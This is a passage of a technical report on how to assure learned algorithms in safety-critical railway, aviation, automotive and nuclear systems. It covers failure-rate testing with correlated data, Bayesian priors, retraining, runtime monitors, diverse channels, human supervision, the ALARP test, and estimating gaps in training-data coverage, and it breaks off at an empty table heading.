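Gleirscher and colleagues also reject plain sampling for small error probabilities, because it needs too many pictures. They propose to analyse the network mathematically and divide the pictures that it recognises as obstacles into classes. Testers then draw random obstacle pictures until every class has appeared, and the developers retrain the network if many pictures fit no class. This should expose common kinds of obstacle that the network misses. But if a kind makes up one in 10,000 pictures, 3,000 random draws have a 74% chance of not including it.

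### From a system target to a single picture

Testers also need a target failure rate. Pai derives one for an aircraft braking system that uses a camera and a network to detect no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The system warns the pilot, who is also watching for the signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight for missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so the system must miss fewer than one sign in 5,000.

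As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 pictures, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each picture has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}\;\le\;2\times10^{-4}$$

This holds for $p$ up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. By this calculation, a network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten is good enough. Pai calculates that the testers need at least 26,393 independent pictures to check that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one.

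But successive pictures show the same sign in the same light, so the misses are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Pai defends the formula as a way to set the requirement and wants testers to verify the network on real sequences, without assuming independence. That defence is only partly convincing. A network that misses every picture of one sign in ten, perhaps because those signs are dirty, meets the requirement for single pictures, but the system's failure rate is then 500 times the limit. Testers would have to count approaches to a sign instead of pictures, and by the rule of three they would need 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

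Test footage has the same problem. Suppose testers have 30,000 frames, taken from 300 videos of 100 frames each, and the correlation between failures in any two frames of the same video is 0.5. With $m$ frames per video and correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{30{,}000}{1+99\times0.5}\approx 594$$

If the algorithm makes no errors in these frames, the testers can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 200, not 1 in 10,000. To claim a lower rate, they need more scenes. Filming each scene for longer would barely help, because even endless videos of the same 300 scenes would provide only as much information as 600 independent frames.

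*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) includes a correction of this kind. The researchers predict a person's movements near a robot and test the predictions on overlapping stretches of recorded motion. Before calculating an upper limit on the failure probability, they reduce the number of test cases according to how long failures tend to persist.

### How often each situation arises

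Software engineers call the frequencies with which situations arise in use the operational profile. If situation $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of all demands and the algorithm fails in it with probability $p_s$, the overall failure probability is

$$p=\sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

The level-crossing detector, for example, missed 1.18% of people at a crossing where few used wheelchairs and 5.5% at one next to a rehabilitation clinic, so its record at the first crossing would not justify using it at the second.

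Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the operational profile in future use must be identical to the one in the records, because a single difference can be enough to make the software fail. Some programs stop performing their normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The operating history a supplier provides will usually leave this mode out. If the new use occasionally produces that combination, the program will keep failing despite its excellent record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

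These examples concern conventional software, but the same condition applies to the driving record of a robotaxi company such as Waymo or the validation of a medical algorithm at one hospital. If the condition is taken literally, no outdoor system can meet it, since no two days of traffic are identical. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves find it implausible that anyone could show that even an operating system meets it.

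Measuring the failure rate also requires testers to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 looks like 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026) illustrate how hard failures can be to recognise in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, using a monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, and someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor brakes needlessly twice and fails to brake twice. A coarser log might record the four failures without saying which type each was. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

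### A test that someone else can repeat

An audit catalogue from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA puts these conditions in more practical terms. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), developers must define the algorithm's domain statistically by describing how the inputs arise in practice, the technical requirements for recording them, and how to draw a random sample. A third party can then draw its own independent sample and repeat the test.

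The sampling rule can change what a result means. Suppose an algorithm looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and the rest red. In a simple random sample, it could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If half of the sample is red, a score of 80% means that it got at least 60% of the red parts right. The developers have to choose between these samples before they see any results, because the choice is a decision about what the algorithm is for.

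They must also set a minimum performance in advance, based on the risk. If the minimum is 90% and the algorithm gets 94 of 100 test cases right, it does not pass, because an algorithm with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, also 94%, it passes, because the chance falls to 3.2%, below the usual 5% cutoff.

The developers must not inspect the test data or train on anything that overlaps with it. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early pneumonia detector whose developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and the validation data. The model did worse after a later revision ensured that no patient appeared in both.

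Schweighofer and colleagues call a sample "representative" if it follows the definition of the domain. This criterion is clearer than whether a data set looks varied enough. But people may read the definition differently, so the catalogue relies on how an average informed user would understand it. Statistical tests can't resolve ambiguities in the definition, such as whether "rain" includes a cloudburst.

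### Estimates for each situation

Developers can collect evidence from real use before they trust an algorithm by running it in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs and its answers are logged but control nothing. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to use such logs without averaging over very different conditions. The method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. If it is unclear which situation the system was in, the observation is split according to the probability of each. For example, if there is an 80% probability that it was raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then combines the estimated failure rates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

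The method was tested on a network that detects people in street pictures. The pictures came from a public collection with labels for weather and time of day, so the test did not show how shadow mode works on the road.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
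| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The method starts each count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so five out of 22 becomes six out of 24, or 25%. This has little effect on large counts and keeps small ones from producing extreme estimates. The network had only one chance to detect a truck on a foggy night and missed it, so the estimated detection rate is 33% instead of zero, with a warning that it is very uncertain.

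Herd and colleagues regard the result for fog mainly as a reason to collect more data, but it may already show that the rate in fog is lower than the overall 65%. A standard 95% interval for five out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, well below the overall rate. But this assumes 22 independent cases, and several of the people may have been in the same picture.

Herd and colleagues list further limits of the method. It counts a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away and mostly hidden, never gives older observations less weight, and assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Each new condition also multiplies the number of situations, so most would soon have hardly any data. The overall figure leaves out any situation that nobody has defined.

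### Using what the assessor already believes

The rule of three ignores everything the assessor knows about how the developers built the algorithm. Its 95% confidence means that an algorithm with a failure rate above the limit would complete such a clean run at most 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that calculating that probability requires Bayesian inference, which starts from the assessor's beliefs before testing, called the prior, and updates them with the results.

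A complete prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as a statement that the assessor is 80% confident that the rate is below some value. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most $b$, and the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that it is at most a stricter value $\varepsilon$. The worst prior puts all of the confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that the assessor's statement allows. It puts the rest just above $b$, where the algorithm is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are

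$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}\right)^{n}\approx\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(b-\varepsilon)n}$$

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. The table gives the number of trials for $b$ = 1 in 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
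| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with high confidence can skip most of the 30,000 trials, while one who starts with little confidence needs more trials than the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

That confidence needs a basis, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests evidence from development and verification, such as proofs about parts of the algorithm's behaviour. Checks on the training data could also contribute, so even someone who wants to measure failure rates has a reason to care about them. However, the last row of the table shows that an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests, and commercial pressure might tempt an assessor to feel sure. It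 is also a strong assumption to begin 90% confident that a learned algorithm is ten times better than it needs to be.

The prior matters even more when the assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors who suspect that failures come in clusters. They find that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a growing run of successes eventually reduces it. In some cases, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one. This may be because a perfect record could be a long lucky spell, while isolated failures suggest that failures do not cluster.

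### When the model changes

Developers retrain models often, and a test result applies only to the exact parameters that were tested. Critics therefore object that testing must start over after every retraining. Schweighofer and colleagues agree that a changed model needs a new test. They add that testing new versions until one passes is not safe. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 51%.

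They recommend deciding in advance how to divide the permitted 5% among versions. In a fixed sequence, the testers examine each version at the full 5% but stop at the first failure. The fallback procedure lets them continue after a failure. Suppose the developers plan three versions and assign them 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. If the first version passes, its 2.5% carries over and the second is tested at 4%. If the first fails, the second is tested at only its own 1.5%. For a target of 1 in 10,000, testing at 1.5% requires about 42,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000. The correction therefore adds less testing than repeating the trials for every version.

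Other researchers try to keep some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

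Only the season changes in this example, not the software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The 2020 study of operational testing extends the method to new versions of a vehicle, but someone still has to justify the belief that the new version is no worse. That is harder after retraining a network than after a change of season, because a retrained network can miss things it used to find.

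Developers can also collect new evidence faster by running the new version in shadow mode across the whole fleet while the old one stays in control. Salako and Muhammad describe another approach, in which the operator releases a system in stages and expands its use as safe operation accumulates, so that few people are at risk while there is little evidence. How well these approaches work depends on the target. The fleet of 1,000 trains could restart the count after every retraining and reach the lenient end of SIL 1 in under three weeks, but at SIL 4 the developers would replace the model many times before the first count was complete.

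## The view that the system must stay safe when the algorithm is wrong

Some engineers conclude that a safety case should not depend on showing that a learned algorithm is extremely reliable. They expect flaws in the data to cause flaws in the algorithm, some of which no check will catch, so they rely on the surrounding system for safety.

Adelard argues for this view in the most detail. Without a complete specification, engineers cannot list all the ways the algorithm might be wrong, and retraining it to correct one error may introduce others. For example, the developers of the 1990s pneumonia networks noticed the error about asthma but probably missed a similar one about chest pain.

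Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently be shown to reach the reliability expected of conventional technology. This conclusion is more cautious and better supported than the study's other judgement, that *achieving* such reliability is mostly infeasible. A particular network may well be very reliable, but an assessor can't rely on that without confirming it. Adelard bases its conclusion on reasoning about how developers build and test such models, not on measured failure rates.

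Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue from general principles that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for AI. They would trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler components that engineers can check by conventional means. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the goal as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". (Bloomfield also co-wrote Adelard's earlier study for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), so these sources are not independent of each other.)

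### Outputs that cannot do harm

Suppose a learned algorithm adjusts a coolant valve to keep the temperature in a plant steady. Engineers calculate that any setting between 40% and 60% open is safe, and they fit mechanical stops at both ends of that range. The algorithm can't move the valve past the stops, however wrong it is, so nobody has to judge whether a particular output is correct. Software could impose the same limits, but it would then have to meet the required safety integrity level.

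The calculation has to cover everything the algorithm can do within the limits. With two valves, 60% might be safe for either one but not for both at once. Adelard also warns that learned algorithms can overreact to noise in their inputs and make the output oscillate. If the valve could swing from one stop to the other every few seconds, the engineers would have to show that this is safe or limit its speed as well. Such an analysis is feasible for a few settings, or for a robot that works in a closed cell and is too weak to damage anything, but not for a car that plans its own route.

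Limits also make the algorithm less useful. If the best valve setting on a hot day is 70% and the limits exclude it, the algorithm can't use it. Adelard accepts this loss but considers optimisation well suited to such limits, because an algorithm can still even out temperatures or reduce wear within the safe range. Operators could widen the range if engineers later show that more settings are safe. Even a random number generator would be just as safe when connected to the same valve, so operators must still show that the algorithm is useful.

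### A conventional monitor that can overrule the algorithm

Braband and Schäbe suggest supporting the algorithm with a "sufficiently simple" conventional system that has the necessary safety integrity level (SIL). This system checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. Because safety then depends entirely on this system, the algorithm no longer needs an extensive safety assessment.

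For example, a learned algorithm might choose a train's speed to save energy while a conventional monitor makes sure that the train can stop before the next red signal. If the train is travelling at speed $v$, the brakes take time $t$ to act and the train then slows at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 100 km/h, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², $d$ is about 510 metres. The monitor keeps recalculating $d$ and applies the brakes when the remaining distance falls to $d$ plus a margin. Engineers can check the formula by hand and test the program on either side of the limit, as they would with any conventional software.

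This works because the monitor has its own measurements of speed and distance, can detect the danger without repeating the algorithm's task, and has time to bring the train to a safe state, usually a standstill. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state, so a monitor for camera-guided landing, the application studied in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), would need another response, such as breaking off the landing.

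Monitors can also check the algorithm's internal state or the surroundings, such as whether there is enough light for the camera. Adelard is wary of relying on internal state and says engineers should not treat a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also depend on the training data, so they can inherit its gaps. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends keeping AI out of the monitor, because engineers need more confidence in the monitor than in the component it guards.

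A monitor covers only the hazards its designers considered. The signal monitor, for example, would not prevent the algorithm from taking the train down the wrong line. In experiments with random faults in an automated car's high-level commands, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly found that guarding the car's motion alone did not ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a separate safety layer backs up a car's learned obstacle detector, but the layer's guarantee does not cover independent functions such as lane detection. If the layer relies on learned software to determine which lane an obstacle is in, a mistake about the lane could still make it ignore a car straight ahead.

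### Errors that the monitor shares

Suppose an algorithm errs dangerously on 1 demand in 100 and its monitor misses 1 such error in 1,000. The system fails only when both go wrong:

$$P(\text{system fails})=P(\text{algorithm errs})\times P(\text{monitor misses}\mid\text{algorithm errs})$$

If the misses are independent of the algorithm's errors, the result is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is at the strict end of the SIL 4 band. But suppose the monitor is itself a learned model trained on the same data as the algorithm. It may then miss 1 in 10 of the algorithm's errors, which makes the result 1 in 1,000. The system is now a hundred times less safe, although the algorithm errs no more often and the monitor may still do very well on ordinary test cases.

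Even a small overlap between the algorithm's errors and the monitor's matters. Let $c$ be the share of the algorithm's errors caused by a gap in the training data it shares with the monitor, such as a kind of obstacle that never appears. If the monitor misses all of these errors and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, its miss rate is $c+(1-c)/1{,}000$.

| Share of the algorithm's errors due to the shared gap | Errors the monitor misses | System failures per demand |
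|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 10.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |

A gap behind only 1% of the errors is enough to take the system out of the SIL 4 band.

Testing the monitor on ordinary inputs would not reveal this, because only its performance on the algorithm's errors matters. By the rule of three, testers would have to see it catch 3,000 of those errors in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the algorithm makes one error per 100 demands, that takes 300,000 demands, as many as they would need to show directly that the whole system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. They could save time by feeding the monitor artificial errors, but they would have to show that these resemble the real ones. A monitor therefore saves little testing unless engineers can establish its reliability by analysis, which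 is a strong reason to take Braband and Schäbe's condition of simplicity seriously.

### A second, diverse channel

A second channel does the same job as the first by different means. For example, Adelard's 2021 study suggests comparing the distance measured by lidar, a laser scanner, with the distance measured by a stereo camera. It also calculates the benefit of combining five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right with probability

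$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,5-i}=0.991$$

Taking a majority vote among the sensors reduces the error rate from 10% to 0.9%, but only if the sensors fail independently. According to the study, all of them may consistently fail to identify a kind of object that was missing from the training data. If 2% of the objects on a line are of that kind, the majority vote will miss at least 2% of objects, and adding more sensors won't help. Rain is less of a problem because it tends to cause inconsistent errors, which the system can detect when its sensors disagree.

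The same study cites results on a public collection of street videos, where one pedestrian-tracking program missed 24% of pedestrians' individual appearances but tracked 22% of the people for less than a fifth of their time in view. Its misses may therefore have clustered strongly on the same people. These results are several years old and compare successive pictures rather than separate channels, but a second network trained on the same pictures could easily have the same trouble.

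Developers sometimes try to create diversity by training a second model on the same examples in a different order or on a subset of them. Adelard considers the effect unpredictable and expects that greater diversity may be needed when data is incorrect or requirements are incomplete. A different type of sensor can help with glare, and a separately collected data set can fill some gaps, but neither will help if both models were built from a specification that left out wheelchair users.

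The rule for combining the channels also matters. If a train brakes whenever either of two independent channels detects an obstacle, and each misses 10% of obstacles, the pair misses 1%. But if each channel gives a false alarm on 1% of pictures without obstacles, the pair gives one on about 2%.

### A person with time to act

A remote supervisor could watch the train's camera feed and brake if the algorithm doesn't. At 100 km/h the train needs 510 metres to stop. If the supervisor can first see an obstacle at 600 metres, the train covers the spare 90 metres in just over three seconds. In that time the supervisor has to spot the obstacle, realise that the train isn't braking, and press the button. By contrast, an engineer who receives a warning about a slowly developing fault in a pump may have days to check it.

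Braband and Schäbe write that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. That is reasonable for the pump but too lenient for the train, because being able to override a system helps little if there is no time to do it. Adelard explains that supervision works only if people can tell when to intervene and can still reach a safe state. They also need information that doesn't come from the algorithm and the skill to do the task themselves. For nuclear sites, Adelard considers it most realistic to involve a person in all of the algorithm's decisions, or at least the key ones, but notes that this may not suit tasks that require rapid decisions.

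People overlook errors even when they have time to catch them. They come to rely on a system that is usually right, and they ignore one that often raises false alarms. The doctors who could overrule the health-cost score, for instance, corrected little of its bias. An organisation may also keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame.

Better displays and training can help, but reversing the roles is more promising, so that the operator makes the decision and the algorithm raises an alert if it disagrees. The algorithm can then add protection even if it catches only some of the operator's mistakes. Adelard suggests this for complex or monotonous tasks, but cautions that operators may start to depend on the alerts and lose their skills.

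### Tasks with no conventional check

A conventional program can easily monitor a train's speed, but no conventional program can check every "track clear" decision. If one could, the railway would not need the learned algorithm. Engineers can work around this limit only by changing what they check or how they use the system.

A simpler check is whether something solid is on the track, which a laser scanner can report without identifying the object. If the scanner does this reliably up to 50 metres, a train with the same brakes as before can stop within that distance from speeds of up to about 29 km/h. Below that speed, the scanner protects the train from any solid obstacle, even if the camera algorithm misses it. At 100 km/h, the train has to start braking 460 metres before the scanner can detect the obstacle, so safety depends on the algorithm again. The arrangement might suit a depot or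 a slow freight line, but it does little for an express train, where the algorithm would be most useful.

For some tasks, such as designing a component or planning a robot's movements, engineers can test an algorithm's proposals in a conventional simulation before anyone uses them. Adelard notes that a single good design among many failures is enough, so the algorithm can be useful even if it fails most of the time. Engineers need a simulation that can show when a proposal is bad, and time to run it.

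### When a false alarm does harm

A monitor adds its own risk when it intervenes needlessly. Suppose it stops a passenger train by mistake once in 1,000 hours, and 1 in 10,000 emergency stops seriously injures a standing passenger. The rate of serious injuries from false alarms is then

$$10^{-3}\times10^{-4}=10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

That equals the whole tolerable rate that Gleirscher and colleagues adopted for their freight-train detector. Adelard likewise warns that an increase in needless shutdowns may cancel the benefit of adding AI to a plant. Engineers can make the response gentler. The monitor might first slow the train and use the emergency brake only if the danger persists, but this again takes time. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce needless stops, but the monitor would miss more dangers.

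### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually write "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* treats the two phrases as requiring the same tests.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains how inspectors apply the test, which goes back to the 1949 court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A site's operator must ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do so. It can reject a measure only if the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the operator can afford the measure does not count.

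Suppose workers enter a radioactive cell 50 times a year to inspect pipes, and each visit carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. Their total risk is 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A robot guided by a learned algorithm could replace them, but it would get stuck about once a year, and retrieving it would be five times as dangerous as an inspection. The risk would still fall to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, a tenth of what it was, provided the robot finds faults as well as the workers do. If it got stuck ten times a year, the risk would be the same as before.

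The operator must also consider further measures, such as a winch that pulls out the stuck robot. Over 20 years, the winch would prevent an expected 0.001 cases of serious harm. If the operator values preventing one case at £2 million, that benefit is worth £2,000. A cost of £3,000 would be slightly disproportionate to the benefit, which doesn't justify leaving the winch out, but a cost of £200,000 would probably be grossly disproportionate. For costs in between, the operator has to use judgement, and ONR describes the test as primarily qualitative. The operator must also consider conventional alternatives. If a remote-controlled robot could do the job as well and as reliably, the learned algorithm would be hard to justify.

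For familiar risks, operators can usually satisfy the test by following established good practice. ONR says good practice is less helpful in novel cases, where operators must give a more detailed justification. It also expects them to count any risk that a safety measure adds, including the risk that it activates when it shouldn't. ONR expects operators to prefer engineered protection to procedures, so a supervisor alone would be a weak safeguard wherever a monitor is practicable.

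The benefits of AI can justify its use only if the remaining risk is tolerable, and the British government is reviewing what counts as tolerable. A government-commissioned review recommended that ministers, instead of individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk (Nuclear Engineering International). The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). But *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September.

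An operator who relies on the surrounding system still needs some evidence about the algorithm, because the comparison depends on how often the robot gets stuck or overlooks a fault. But the operator may need far less evidence than it takes to show that an algorithm meets the SIL 4 limit, which requires about 30,000 trials. Getting stuck ten times a year means failing on one inspection in five. If the robot completes 14 trial inspections without getting stuck, in conditions like those in the cell, the operator can be 95% confident that it will get stuck on fewer than one inspection in five.

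## Can training data cover the situations a system will meet?

The three views of safety differ first on coverage. Engineers who specify their data expect to show that it includes every situation that matters, while those who build a safe system around the algorithm assume the data will always miss some. People who measure failure rates need a fair sample rather than full coverage, but a danger too rare to appear in the training data may also be missing from their sample.

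Developers of a driverless train who claim that their pictures cover the operational design domain could mean any of three things:

- They have enough pictures of every condition on their list, such as rain, dusk and level crossings.
- The list itself is complete, so nothing that could affect the detector is missing from it.
- The detector behaves well between the pictures, for instance in drizzle when its pictures show only dry days and downpours.

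Developers can check the listed conditions by counting pictures, and covering only pairs of conditions keeps the number of combinations manageable. But counting will not show that the list omits a condition, such as low sun behind a signal gantry, and even complete counts do not determine how a network behaves in drizzle.

### Events that never got into the data

If an event happens at random, on average once in $m$ miles, the chance that it is absent from $d$ miles of recordings is

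$$P(\text{absent})=e^{-d/m}$$

An event that occurs once per million miles has a 61% chance of being absent from 500,000 miles of data. Three million miles would cut this to 5%, but would contain only about three examples. A developer who wanted 100 examples to train on would need about 100 million miles.

Many such gaps can matter together even if each one matters little. If 1,000 kinds of event each occur once per million miles, about 607 of them will be missing from the 500,000 miles, and a car will meet one of the missing kinds roughly every 1,600 miles.

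The formula also assumes that events occur one at a time and at a steady rate. Many events come in bursts, as when a flood covers every road in a valley. If the event occurs in groups of ten, once per 10 million miles, its average frequency is unchanged, but the chance that it is missing from the data rises from 61% to 95%.

Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) explains that even a million miles of testing could not show every situation, so the company formed a team to invent strange ones and stage them on a test track. Staging makes up for the shortage of examples, but the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in a talk to a NASA workshop that closed-course tests and simulations cover only what someone has already imagined (Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*).

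### Estimating the share of new types

Data can give some indication of what they leave out. Suppose a railway sorts 10,000 objects from its camera logs into types, such as "deer" or "shopping trolley", and 200 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next object is of a new type at

$$\hat P(\text{new type})=\frac{\text{types seen once}}{\text{cases seen}}=\frac{200}{10{,}000}=2\%$$

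This is because 200 of the 10,000 objects in the log are the only ones of their type, so each would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. The next object on the line is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 10,000 objects instead of 9,999. The small bias from this difference shrinks in proportion as the log grows, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

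The estimate needs independent cases from the same distribution as future use. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states it formally under this condition. An estimate from a July log applies to July and may not hold in other months. Counting frames instead of objects would make the estimate invalid. If the only shopping trolley appears in ten frames, it no longer counts as a type seen once, and the estimate can fall to zero even though the next object is as likely to be new as before.

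Coverage also depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the method to include types with too few examples as well as those with none. They tried it on 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. Each step raised the share of recordings in poorly covered types. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples.

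Pal and colleagues found about the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the agreement as evidence that the method works across fields. That seems too generous, because almost any small sample will appear to have poor coverage if someone divides it finely enough. The motion recordings also overlapped by half, so they were far from independent. The more useful result is that the same recordings can look well covered or almost uncovered depending on how engineers divide them. For a train, the right division separates the situations that the detector responds to differently, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

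The method's precision is also limited. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for *n* objects, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 objects, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points, so an estimate of 2% is informative. Guaranteeing a typical error of one in a million from the same bound would take some 600 billion objects. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no formula gives a good relative estimate for every distribution. The method is therefore much better at showing that coverage is poor than at showing that it is good enough for SIL 4.

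A new type is also not the same as a failure. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a detector may handle some rare cases easily without having seen them, while a pedestrian who is mostly hidden is hard to detect however much data there is. What matters is how the two groups contribute to the total. If the detector misses 0.1% of familiar objects and 20% of new ones, and 2% of objects are new, the overall miss rate is

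$$0.98\times0.1\%+0.02\times20\%=0.498\%$$

The new types then account for four-fifths of all misses.

### How many kinds of surprise are left

Koopman's talk compares two imaginary worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer. In both, developers test for a billion miles and fix every kind they meet.

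| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Few or none left | 1.01 million miles |

According to the heavy-tail argument, rare events can be so numerous that together they account for most of the risk, while each is too rare for developers to find and fix. For example, if there are 100,000 kinds of rare event, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful repairs improve safety by 1%.

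Developers can tell which of the two worlds they are in from the Good–Turing count, but not from the overall rate of surprises, which is the same in both at the start. After 100 million miles, both teams will have met about 100 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, about 37 of those surprises will be the only one of their kind so far, compared with nearly all of them if there are 100,000 kinds. A company that sorted its surprises by kind would have a good idea of its prospects after a tenth of the testing.

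In 2018 Koopman raised a "heavy tail distribution" only as a possibility. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a later essay by Koopman, argues more definitely that rare cases have proved too numerous for developers to catch them all, and that many are unusual only in how they combine ordinary things. For example, any reasonable data set includes people, poles and stop signs, but what a car should do depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car may go once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole to direct traffic, the car must wait until the sign turns.

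Even a complete list of the things a car might encounter would not cover their combinations. A hundred familiar things form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Most of these combinations make no difference to how a car should drive, but engineers have no systematic way to pick out the ones that do.

Examples of this kind show that there are many different rare situations, but they don't measure the total risk from them. Driving companies have the logs to do that. Koopman's forecast that acceptable handling of rare cases is "easily a decade away" is a judgement, and it concerns cars on open roads. A metro in a closed tunnel meets far fewer combinations of conditions. Koopman also accepts that nobody needs to catch every case, only enough of them that the public can tolerate the remaining risk. But finding a case may not be enough to fix it. The essay argues from Waymo's trouble with stopped school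 buses that more training can fail to correct the behaviour.

### What EASA's project could measure

From May 2022 to May 2024, three organizations looked for practical ways to show that data are complete and representative, as part of EASA's €1.475 million MLEAP project. They were the French testing laboratory LNE, the consultancy Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis, and their conclusions are not EASA policy. They found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 to test, first on small practice sets and then on aviation tasks where the methods applied. The closing slides from EASA (2024) describe the results. The damage photographs in the table show aircraft with dents or lightning strikes.

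| Method | Tried on | Result and limits |
|---|---|---|
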